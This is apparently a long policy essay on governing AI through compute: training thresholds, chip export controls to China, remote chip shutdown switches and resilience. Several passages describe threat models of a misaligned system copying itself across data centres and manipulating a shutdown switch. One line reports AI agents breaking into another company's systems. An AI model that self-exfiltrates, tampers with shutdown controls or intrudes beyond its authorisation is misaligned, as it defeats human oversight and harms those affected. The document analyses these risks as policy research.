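Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, start from the risk of misalignment. They expect that AI much smarter than people would probably lead to human extinction if developers built it with present methods. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets out a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards such AI, possibly for decades.

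The treaty would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of $10^{23}$ would apply to further training of existing models, because governments can't recall models that people have already downloaded. The main limit is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train.

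To make these limits enforceable, the treaty would require owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of that size would need about a week to perform $10^{22}$ operations. It would need about two years to reach $10^{24}$, so a secret run on one small cluster would be too slow to be practical.

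Scher and colleagues also argue that a halt would help with misuse, mass unemployment and international instability, so people who don't fear misalignment could support it too. Lewis's check is whether an added reason has changed the proposal, and here the result is mixed. The treaty would let people keep using existing models, so it would do little about attacks those models already make possible. It would also restrict research into better algorithms, which makes sense if any route to superintelligence is unacceptable but is a very indirect way to stop a criminal. The other risks do have some influence on when the halt would end, since Scher and colleagues suggest that before ending it governments might want controls on misuse and solutions to concentrated power, as well as years of successful alignment research.

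In a short talk, *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* (2025), Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University starts from market concentration. He divides the AI industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and argues that policymakers have focused on chips and on content such as deepfakes but neglected the cloud. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about two-thirds of the cloud market. They also design chips, build models and invest in other AI companies, and he says cloud companies give the firms they have invested in priority over start-ups.

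He compares them to American railways at the start of the twentieth century, when railway companies had 90% of the market in coal. A steel mill that needed coal then depended on a company that controlled both the fuel and its delivery. States, and later the federal government, passed laws against discriminatory pricing. For the cloud, Ramzanali suggests three established tools:

- Interoperability rules would make it easier for customers to combine services or switch providers.
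- Non-discrimination rules would stop a cloud company from favouring its own businesses and partners.
- Structural separation would stop one company from owning both the cloud service and the businesses that depend on it.

Ramzanali discusses economic harm, not catastrophe, but his tools would appeal to anyone who thinks the greatest danger is a few companies controlling a technology that everyone needs. They don't require a limit on training. If they worked, more companies could afford to train large models, which Scher and colleagues would think makes the situation worse. Under the treaty, a start-up with equal access to the cloud still couldn't train a large model.

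The two approaches are partly compatible. Scher and colleagues say that owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely. They would then depend on its operator, so the treaty would probably need non-discrimination rules like those Ramzanali wants. Separation could also make monitoring more reliable. Sastry and colleagues worry that cloud companies have a financial motive to grant too much access, and a company that owns part of its customer has even more reason to overlook a violation.

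Still, the overlap in infrastructure is smaller than premise 4 requires. A regulator enforcing Ramzanali's rules would need to examine contracts, prices and ownership, but not what each chip was computing. Barnett himself says that comprehensive monitoring may not be directly useful to governments that rely on legal liability or on companies' own safety reports. Inspecting chips and inspecting invoices both count as "acting on compute", but money spent on one does little for the other.

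### When training compute stops tracking capability

The measures and the treaty are both based on the assumption that dangerous models take a lot of compute to train. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that this assumption is becoming less reliable.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI had very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding. Developers usually train a model first to learn from an enormous collection of text (pre-training), and then to behave in particular ways, such as reasoning through a problem before it answers (post-training). Until 2024, most developers used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods then made post-training so effective that a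 developer could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute.

In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that once required spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training now requires $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. A rule triggered by training compute could therefore have covered the older, weaker model but not the newer one.

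This may have been a temporary departure from the trend. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to train GPT-6 with more compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training was growing too fast to remain a small share of the total for much more than another year. Epoch also noted that when a large model produces the training data for a small one, it is unclear whether the small model's total should include the compute that went into the large one. A developer who didn't count it might stay under the threshold even if the trend resumes.

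Better algorithms have a steadier effect, but estimates of how much compute they save each year vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2- to 6-fold yearly reduction in the compute needed for a given capability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a figure of about 3, and adds that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. Together these would cut the cost of a given capability almost fourfold a year. Barnett reports estimates from 3 to 60. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models that matched earlier ones with less compute and found reductions of 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10. It called this method "quite unreliable".

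The table shows how long, at each rate, the compute needed for a given capability would take to fall to a hundredth of its present level. The treaty's limit of $10^{24}$ operations is a hundredth of the reporting threshold of $10^{26}$.

| Yearly reduction in compute | Where the figure appears | Time to reach a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Low end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 6.6 years |
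| 3 times | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | High end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2.6 years |
| 10 times | Median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2 years |
| 60 times | High end in Barnett | 1.1 years |

So a government that set a threshold today would not know whether the threshold would need a major revision in one year or in six.

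There is some evidence that these rates overstate the gains for small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the progress came from innovations that help more as models get larger. It estimated a total gain of about 3,360 times at the scale of leading models, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 times over a decade. For a run of $10^{16}$ operations, the gain could be only 20 times, which is less than the improvement in hardware over the same period. If that pattern holds at larger scales, someone with a few hidden chips benefits less from new algorithms than a large company does. But $10^{16}$ is a hundred million times smaller than the treaty's limit, so the result gives little indication of how quickly that limit would become ineffective.

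People can also obtain a dangerous capability without training a model themselves. A model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a few, according to Barnett. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* estimated that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year, through open models that run on a personal computer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that adapting such a model typically takes less than 1% of its pre-training compute. Users can also get better results from a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes this as a separate loophole in training thresholds, and warns that a rule triggered by heavy computation during use would become less effective in the same way, as models became more efficient to run.

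Some specialised models can do a lot with little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than $10^{23}$ operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 needed. People use it mainly for medical and biological research, but a model that helped design pathogens might need no more compute than AlphaFold 2 did.

Sastry and colleagues offer a partial answer. Although a given level of capability gets cheaper to reach, the most capable models at any time still need a great deal of compute, as long as larger runs keep producing better models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. Regulators could therefore keep watching the few leading developers even after others had matched what those developers could do a year or two earlier.

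This answer is more useful for some risk sources than for others. The risks from races and concentrated power depend largely on who is ahead, so information about the leaders remains valuable. Misuse depends more on what a model can do in absolute terms. A model that can guide someone through making a biological weapon is still dangerous after a better one appears, although defenders may by then have better tools. With misalignment, the first system capable of escaping human control would probably be a leading model that regulators were watching. If it didn't cause a catastrophe, cheaper systems with the same abilities would follow, and regulators might not be watching those. Cheaper training therefore weakens compute governance against all these risks, but probably weakens it against misuse first.

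### Why a shared weakness matters

In the worked example, a cautious government preferred the broad measure to any narrow one because it averted 4 units of harm whichever source dominated. Suppose the broad measure is a compute rule, and there is a 30% chance that cheaper training makes it useless before it is needed. Its expected value drops to 2.8 units and its worst case to 0, the same as a narrow measure's worst case. The rule is still equally good against all four sources, but it no longer has the guaranteed benefit that made the government prefer it.

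Narrow measures can also fail. If each had a 30% chance of failure, splitting the budget over four would have an expected value of 3.5 and a worst case of 0. The difference between the approaches matters more when several sources are dangerous at once. A single compute rule would then have a 30% chance of failing and leaving the government unprotected against all of them, while four measures that failed independently would have only about a 0.8% chance of all failing ($0.3^4$). Real failures are never completely independent, since a sudden jump in AI capabilities could defeat several measures together. But cheaper training, for example, wouldn't stop tests on an AI system that runs a power grid from working.

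Premise 3 responds to uncertainty about the source of the harm. An analyst who varies only the source won't notice this problem, because the compute rule fails for the same reason in every case. The analyst would also have to vary how fast training gets cheaper and how much people can achieve with existing models before calling the rule robust. CFG's exercise varied the course of AI progress but didn't separate the sources, while the first table in this section separates the sources but doesn't vary the course of progress. A proper test would do both. Compute governance would look considerably better in a future where capability still depends on enormous training runs than in one where it doesn't.

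Supporters can accept this and still argue for acting soon. Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, and thinks governments could keep the option of restraint at fairly low cost if they start tracking chips now. On this view, compute governance gives governments time, and its usefulness in ten years matters less. The argument is reasonable, but it means that the measure's value depends on how governments use that time.

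They could also try to repair the rule as it weakens, for example by lowering the threshold each year, but repairs change its effects. At a threefold annual reduction, a threshold of $10^{26}$ would fall to about $10^{24}$ in roughly four years. According to Scher and colleagues, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that level by mid-2025, so the rule would apply to many more organisations than at first. Smaller organisations would find the paperwork harder to afford than the largest companies, which increases the danger of entrenching those companies.

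Governments could also slow the research that makes training cheaper, as the draft treaty would. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Barnett warns that this approach would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves. Scher and colleagues admit banning research is normally a bad idea, but they expect that without a ban, consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. They doubt governments could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

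## Conflicts over who is controlled, by whom and why

Controls on compute may become less effective as training gets cheaper, but if they remain effective, they cause a different problem. A government that controls access to chips can use that control to stop a criminal, hold back a rival country or cripple an opposition party. People who agree that governments should control compute may disagree about which of these uses to allow.

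### A lever without a rule

The objection to premise 4 has four steps:

1. "Compute governance" names a lever, meaning something governments can act on. A rule also needs a controlled party, a controller and a justification.
2. People who hold different framings fill in those parts differently.
3. Someone can therefore support using the lever and still oppose most of the rules that would use it.
4. So wide support for compute governance is weak evidence that any single rule has wide support, and even weaker evidence that any single rule would reduce risk under several framings.

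The table shows how each group might typically fill in the parts. Structural risk has two rows because people who fear races and people who fear concentrated power want to control different parties.

| Framing | Controlled party | Controller | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Customers who buy or rent compute | Cloud companies and police | Keep powerful systems away from attackers |
| Accident | Hospitals, banks and power companies that use AI | Safety inspectors | Stop unreliable systems from doing damage |
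| Misalignment | Leading developers in every country | A national regulator or treaty body | Prevent systems that nobody can control |
| Structural risk (races) | Rival states | A treaty body, or one's own government | Reduce the pressure to take risks |
| Structural risk (concentrated power) | The largest companies, and governments themselves | Courts, parliaments and competition authorities | Stop anyone from dominating everyone else |

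The third step is that every supporter can favour some compute rule without there being a single rule they all favour. In a parliament of 100 members, with 25 adherents of each of the four framings, all 100 could vote that the government should govern compute. If four committees then drafted one rule each, each draft might get only 25 votes.

If the drafts don't conflict, the members can trade votes and pass all four. A rule about cloud customers' identities doesn't interfere with a rule about AI in hospitals. Trading is much harder when one draft gives control to a party that another draft would control. A member who fears misalignment may want an agency that can halt any training run in the country, but a member who fears a seizure of power doesn't want any agency to have that ability. Passing a separate law for her benefit won't help unless it takes away some of the agency's power.

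### Disabling chips remotely

Sastry and colleagues describe a way for a regulator to switch off AI chips remotely. A small extra processor on each chip would hold a cryptographically signed digital certificate. The regulator would renew the certificate periodically, with the chip's manufacturer handling the administration. If the certificate expired, the chip would slow down or stop. The regulator could also change the permitted uses through a software update. The idea is speculative, like their other hardware ideas.

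The mechanism is attractive because it stays with the chip even if someone resells or smuggles it. It could also allow narrower rules. Governments currently aim export controls at whole countries and companies because they can't reliably monitor how anyone uses a chip after the sale.

Any such switch must leave chips either off or running when no signal arrives. If chips stop unless the regulator renews their certificates, a fault in the regulator's computers could stop them everywhere. If they run until they receive a shutdown command, whoever operates them can try to block it.

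Against misuse, the switch could end an attack in progress if investigators knew which chips the attacker was using. It wouldn't stop a criminal who ran a downloaded model on a few ordinary chips. Sastry and colleagues also warn that malicious actors could use the switch to disable computing infrastructure, causing large financial losses and sometimes endangering human life.

A remote switch would help less with accidents, because operators can usually turn off their own faulty systems. It still helps when the operator hasn't noticed the fault or refuses to act. But if a hospital rents compute from the same data centre as the faulty system, switching off the whole building could cause a worse accident.

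The case for the remote switch is strongest when the concern is misalignment. If a system had copied itself to data centres in several countries, it would keep running after its developer shut down the original. The switch might stop all the copies at once, except those on older chips that lacked the mechanism. Sastry and colleagues point out, however, that a misaligned system might manipulate the switch for its own purposes.

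Under the structural framing, the main danger is whoever holds the switch. A government could threaten to cut off a newspaper, an opposition party or another country. Foreign buyers would depend on its goodwill, which would give its rivals a reason to build their own chips. Sastry and colleagues note that centralised power has often suppressed dissent and entrenched inequality, and that companies may try to use the state's power for their own ends.

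Two works from 2025 suggest that AI could make concentrated power more dangerous. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that people who seized power in the past needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials who could refuse. Advanced AI could do much of these people's work without refusing. Someone who also controlled a switch for disabling AI chips could turn off everyone else's AI systems and keep their own running.

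Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Governments and economies serve people partly because they depend on human labour and cooperation, and that dependence shrinks as AI takes over the work, even if nobody plans a coup. A government that is accountable to its voters when it receives the switch might therefore be much less accountable twenty years later.

These arguments don't count against every switch. A company that planned a coup with its own AI systems would need many chips, and a court with the power to shut those chips down might prevent it. People who fear concentrated power could support giving that switch to a court but oppose giving it to a president.

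One way to limit abuse is to divide control of the switch among several keyholders, much as Sastry and colleagues suggest for approving large training runs. To illustrate the trade-off between preventing abuse and acting promptly in an emergency, suppose there are five keyholders, each with an independent 10% chance of being corrupt and a 90% chance of agreeing promptly in a real emergency. These numbers are invented.

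| Keys needed to shut chips down | Chance that corrupt keyholders can abuse the switch | Chance that it works in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | Almost 100% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 99% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 59% |

Requiring three of five keys looks like an excellent compromise only if the keyholders are independent, so the method of appointing them matters more than the cryptography. If one president appoints all five, and there is a 10% chance that she picks people who will do whatever she asks, the risk of abuse is at least 10% however many keys the switch needs.

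### Chip exports to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. These controls are a real-world example of compute governance, and they changed direction twice in about a year.

In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, began reviewing applications case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to US customers for domestic use, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and chips imported into the United States on their way to China faced a 25% tariff.

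Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from that generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November it announced without explanation that it was no longer shipping them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. China had its own restrictions on H200 imports because it wanted its technology companies to use domestic chips. Financial Express reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland.

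Chinese companies had also been renting American chips in other countries. On 19 November the United States brought in a rule to limit this (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

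"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second times the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume in their draft treaty, a cluster of that size would need about two weeks to perform $10^{24}$ operations and four years to perform $10^{26}$. A Chinese company could therefore stay below the threshold and still exceed the treaty's limit within a month, but it could hardly match today's largest training runs.

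By early December, Congress was considering four bills. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes them:

- The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a larger role in changes to export rules.
- The Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track the location of advanced chips and report suspected diversion.
- The Match Act would press allies to restrict sales and maintenance of chipmaking equipment for China.
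- The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over rented compute.

Several lawmakers wanted to attach these proposals to the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested that the president might have to bargain.

### What the controls do under each framing

Someone who fears misuse can support the controls because they make it harder for hostile armies and state-backed hackers to train powerful systems. However, the November rule selects companies by the location of their headquarters, so it covers a Chinese firm that designs medicines but not a criminal group based in an unlisted country. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS expects suppliers to keep records of the data centre's checks on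 its customers, including who owns them. Those records could help investigators find a suspicious customer but contain little about what the customer is computing.

The controls do almost nothing about accidents. Their effect on misalignment depends on what American developers do with their lead. If they use it to test their systems more carefully, the controls may help. If they would build the same dangerous system anyway, slowing Chinese competitors doesn't prevent it. Chip tracking could eventually help to verify a treaty, but China would have to sign it, and may be less willing to after years of restrictions.

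Under the structural framing, the value of the controls depends mainly on whether they calm the race or intensify it. Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026) reports that China objected to "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. But the two presidents met that week and, in the Chinese account, promised more cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* expected Beijing to answer further restrictions in kind, with a tariff truce due to expire on 10 January 2027. These reactions are too recent and too mixed to show a lasting effect on the race.

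The long-term effect of cutting off chips may be easier to predict. Sastry and colleagues argue that it strengthens China's incentive to build a supply chain without American involvement. This would be extremely hard, but if it succeeded, every government would be less able to govern AI through compute. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* similarly points out that Huawei, a Chinese chipmaker, gains a protected home market when Nvidia leaves. So a government that uses the concentrated supply chain against a rival may make it less concentrated, which would make a worldwide limit on training harder to enforce. China's own import restrictions suggest that it would have pursued independence anyway, so the controls may only have sped this up.

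The export controls also support the lever-and-rule objection. In January 2026 a senior American official defended sales to China as good for the country's technology industry. Ten months later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule against indirect access, citing national security. BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) treats that wording as a sign that the agencies were split. The law firm also points out that BIS had previously advised that its rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, which leaves the bureau's legal authority open to question.

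The target of export controls can change. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls led to the suspension, for several weeks, of two models from Anthropic, an American developer. Voters who supported export controls to slow foreign rivals may not have expected them to restrict an American company's products. Supporting the controls also leaves open whether the president or Congress should decide who gets a licence.

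### Beliefs that people can reasonably reject

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the justification for such restrictions. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they defend the principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Requiring AI developers to hold a licence restricts freedom in a way that publicly funding defences against AI risks does not. If the main reason for the licence is a belief that AI may escape human control, citizens who reasonably reject that belief have grounds to object to the law.

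Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the argument, which a government might make, that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies the restriction. They say nobody has a sound basis for estimating that chance, since there is no set of similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They also doubt that compromise will help. Nonproliferation, which limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, might help contain a superintelligence but would increase market concentration. Making AI widely available has the opposite effects. Improving transparency is one of the few measures they regard as helpful whichever view is right.

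A serious difficulty with their principle is that it requires the state to justify restricting a company without requiring the company to justify the risk it imposes on everyone else. People who believe that the company's next training run could kill them haven't consented to that risk and can't opt out of it. Defenders can argue that state coercion needs a special justification because citizens can't refuse it, but citizens can't refuse a catastrophe either. Democracies already restrict nuclear power and new medicines when experts disagree about the danger.

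Broad measures offer a better way to satisfy the principle. A rule may be legitimate without a shared justification if each reasonable person has some reason of her own to accept it. Someone who dismisses the risk from superintelligence could accept a duty to report large training runs because the reports would reveal how much of the industry a few companies control. The expected-value calculation leaves out this reason to prefer broad measures because it counts only the harm a measure averts, not whether the state may rightly impose it.

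The same argument limits how strict a broad rule can be. Concerns about competition may lead a person to accept a reporting rule for training runs above $10^{26}$ operations, but they give that person no similar reason to accept a ban on runs above $10^{24}$. Only a belief about misalignment supports such a severe ban, so people who reasonably reject the belief can also reject the ban. Supporters of the ban would then have to argue that the danger outweighs the principle.

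### Guardrails for compute rules

Sastry and colleagues recommend five guardrails against abuse:

- Leave small-scale AI computing, and computing that has nothing to do with AI, outside the rules.
- Use methods and technologies that protect privacy.
- Control compute only where the risk justifies acting before any harm has occurred.
- Regularly review which technologies the rules cover.
- Attach substantive and procedural safeguards to every control.

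In early 2024, renting enough compute for a run of $10^{26}$ operations would have cost at least $100 million, so a rule with that threshold would not affect individuals, university laboratories or start-ups. The threshold is a good answer to the fear that officials will look through private computers, but a poor one to the fear of concentrated power. Control is worth the most at the largest data centres, and a switch that worked only on those could still shut down every major AI company.

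The third guardrail is hard to apply without settling the original dispute, because both sides could endorse it and still disagree about every case. Courts can deal with many kinds of fraud after it happens, but they couldn't do the same after human extinction. People who expect misaligned AI to cause extinction will therefore say that the risk justifies control in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor think control in advance suits AI badly, since developers and regulators can't easily identify the risks before people start using a system.

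Procedural safeguards affect who has power more directly, but governments can drop them most easily when in a hurry. According to Morrison Foerster, the November export rule took effect on the day of publication, while the public had until 19 January 2027 to comment. A plausible reason is that advance notice would have given companies time to rush their shipments. An emergency shutdown of chips would leave even less time. A law could still require a court to review each shutdown within a few days and let the chips' owner appeal.

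### Agreement without shared reasons

Supporters of broad measures can also reply that good laws seldom need a shared justification. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for agreement on a rule or measure among people who disagree about the reasons for it. Governments with very different philosophies accepted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights on this basis. Such an agreement makes most sense when people face an urgent practical problem and can't resolve their underlying dispute soon.

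The expert surveys suggest that disputes about AI risk meet the first condition. People disagree about whether they meet the second, because someone who expects AI to spread slowly has less reason to stop arguing and start legislating. If people agree too early, they may miss a better policy that everyone would have reached through further discussion.

Arms control offers an encouraging precedent. In the 1950s and 1960s, natural and social scientists who opposed missile defences agreed on specific policy goals and kept in contact with Soviet colleagues. Their work helped lead to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited things that each side could count, such as interceptors and launch sites. Each side could use its own satellites to check the other's compliance, without needing to know why the other had signed. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew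 because it had come to see missiles from smaller hostile states as a major threat.

Agreements of this kind can fail during drafting. If the parties can't agree on specific terms, they may settle on a phrase such as "responsible development", which gives them no rule to enforce and makes their disagreement harder to notice.

Even a specifically worded law can lead to conflict over enforcement, because no law covers every case. Suppose 100 developers report large training runs and the agency has enough staff to inspect 20. Inspectors who fear misuse will choose the models with the most knowledge of biology, while those who fear misalignment will choose the most capable ones. Inspectors who worry about concentrated power will start with the dominant companies. If the law doesn't set an order, the head of the agency does, and people concerned about one of these risks get most of the benefit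 from a rule that all three groups supported.

The disagreement returns when lawmakers amend the law, even if enforcement has gone well. If cheaper training makes a threshold less effective, people who fear misuse will want to lower it, while people who fear entrenched companies will object to the extra paperwork this would create for small competitors. Both sides can honestly claim to be protecting the law's purpose, because it always had more than one.

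Agreement without shared reasons is therefore most reliable when a rule is specific and officials can apply it without much judgement. A duty to report training runs is a reasonable candidate, but a remote switch is a poor one because the keyholders would have to decide in a crisis whether the danger justified a shutdown. Their decision would depend heavily on their reasons for supporting the switch.

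### "Pacing the Frontier"

The 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier* shows how hard it can be to tell whether people support the same measure or only use the same phrase. It appeared on 28 July with 1,134 signatures from employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The blogger Willison later gave the number as 1,324.

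The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing the frontier of automated AI development. In a passage quoted by Reece (2026), they wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* makes clear that they did not ask for a pause.

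Several framings of AI risk give a reason to sign on to a slowdown. Extra time would let defenders prepare for attackers and researchers look for signs of misalignment. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) emphasises the structural reason that no company can slow down alone without losing ground to competitors.

The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reads the letter as a request for preparation. On that reading, the signatories do support a common measure. A government could fund research on verifying what chips are doing and open talks with other countries, and anyone could check whether it had done so. This is more specific than a call for responsible AI.

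But the signatories haven't agreed on a rule for slowing anyone down. Their request doesn't specify who would set the pace or what would trigger a slowdown. "Frontier" could mean the three or four largest companies, or every developer whose AI systems do research. Fortune calls the wording careful and slightly vague, which probably helped attract so many signatures. According to The Next Web, the same companies had championed openness only days earlier. If pacing meant restricting models that anyone can download, some signatories might no longer support it.

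Someone could test how far the signatories agree by showing them two complete rules. Under one, an American agency would approve every large training run. Under the other, inspectors from several countries, including China, would do so. If most signatories accepted both rules, their agreement would extend beyond the letter's wording. If half accepted only the American agency and the other half only the international inspectors, neither way of carrying out the letter would have majority support.

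Preparing to pace AI might include building tools such as chip tracking and remote switches, which a government that paid for them could later use for other purposes. People who fear concentrated power therefore have a reason to ask what the eventual rule would be before the tools exist.

### Writing the rule down

Readers can check any proposal by specifying five things before asking who supports it: who it covers, who decides, what triggers action, who receives what information, and when the power ends. The table lists these for the November export rule, the request in *Pacing the Frontier* and an invented rule for disabling chips.

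| | US rule on remote access | *Pacing the Frontier* | Invented rule for disabling chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Suppliers and data centres that serve companies based in China and other listed countries | The "frontier", without a definition | Domestic data centres with more than 10,000 AI chips |
| Who decides | BIS | Open | Any three of five keyholders appointed by different institutions |
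| What triggers action | More than 12 million units of processing performance for such companies | Open | Evidence that an AI system is out of its operator's control or is carrying out an attack |
| What information flows | Records of customers and their owners, to suppliers | Open | Location and owner of each chip, to the keyholders |
| When the power ends | When the government changes or withdraws the rule | Open | Each shutdown ends after 72 hours unless a court extends it; the law expires after three years |

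The next step is to judge the completed rule again under each framing. The invented rule would help against misalignment if the runaway system was in a large domestic data centre, but not if it had spread abroad. It could interrupt an attack that used a lot of compute, though few attacks do. It would do little about accidents and could cause one if a hospital depended on the same building, so the drafters would have to add an exemption or a backup. It would barely affect rival states, because the switch would work only on domestic chips.

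People who fear concentrated power have the most to gain from the details. They may well oppose a switch that one official could use without a time limit, but they could consider this version because using it for longer than three days would require a court's consent. For someone who fears misalignment, the same time limit is a defect, because three days may be too short to understand what a runaway system has done, and a judge who doubts the danger could let the chips restart.

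Writing the rule down narrows a vague dispute about compute governance to how long a shutdown may last and who can extend it. The two groups can bargain over those terms, perhaps by allowing two weeks and letting the owner of the chips appeal. If no time limit is acceptable to both, they have no shared rule for using the power to shut down chips, even though both support having it.

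## Resilience as a competing choice on the same principle

People who can't agree on when an official may shut down AI chips could work on measures that don't need such a power. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which also contains their argument about beliefs people can reasonably reject. They start from a principle close to premise 3, that governments should prefer policies that stay helpful, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. But they conclude from it that governments should reject nonproliferation, in which they include licences for AI developers and export controls on chips, and build resilience instead. Resilience is the capacity of a society or system to absorb harm and recover, whatever the cause.

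### Four groups of resilience policy

For Narayanan and Kapoor, resilience involves more than recovering from a disaster. It also means making harm less likely after a shock, such as the theft of a powerful model or a sudden improvement in what terrorists can do with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor sort the policies into four groups:

- Society in general: protect the foundations of democracy, especially those that AI weakens, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
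- Capacity: fund research on AI risks, require transparency from developers, hire technical experts into government and cooperate with other countries.
- Defences: build early warning systems, collect reports of harmful incidents, protect whistleblowers and outside researchers, and encourage defenders to use AI.
- Openness: promote competition, including through open models (which anyone can download and run), make AI widely available for defence, and have several regulators instead of one.

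They call the first three groups "no regret" policies because they expect them to help however AI develops. They admit that the fourth group, which would help if AI is an ordinary technology, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise pursuing it cautiously for now and being ready to change course.

Open models have defensive uses. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company defended itself partly with GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so being ready to change course offers little protection. If export controls fail the robustness test because they could do harm in a world of ordinary AI, then open releases also fail it, since they could do harm in a world of superintelligent AI.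 The principle therefore supports the first three groups but not the fourth.

### The case against nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nonproliferation would be hard to enforce because many organisations already publish their code, data and training methods, and a state can easily afford a leading training run. Criminals could ignore a licence requirement. As training gets cheaper, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller data centres, and a government would need increasingly harsh powers to keep the same degree of control.

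They also think nonproliferation would create new dangers. If only a few companies may build powerful models, many hospitals, banks and power companies will depend on the same ones, and an attacker who finds a flaw in one model can exploit it everywhere. Computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in this way in the 2000s. Restricting access also creates a single point of failure, because a society that relied on the restriction may have no other defences ready if someone leaks a model or a rival learns to train its own. And only researchers at the permitted companies would have the deep access that safety research needs.

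*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, disputes the claim that spreading AI widely makes a society more resilient. It compares the problem to financial sanctions, which a government can tighten more easily when there are a few large banks than when there are thousands of cryptocurrencies. This seems right about emergencies, when a government can give orders to a few AI companies faster than to thousands. But it doesn't answer the worry about shared flaws, because a failure at one company harms far more people when there are only a few.

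The AI Futures Project also argues that most real proposals regulate large companies or set up treaties between states, which would reduce concentrated power and even help open developers compete. That may be true of a cap that affects only the leaders, but it is less convincing for licences that small companies can't afford.

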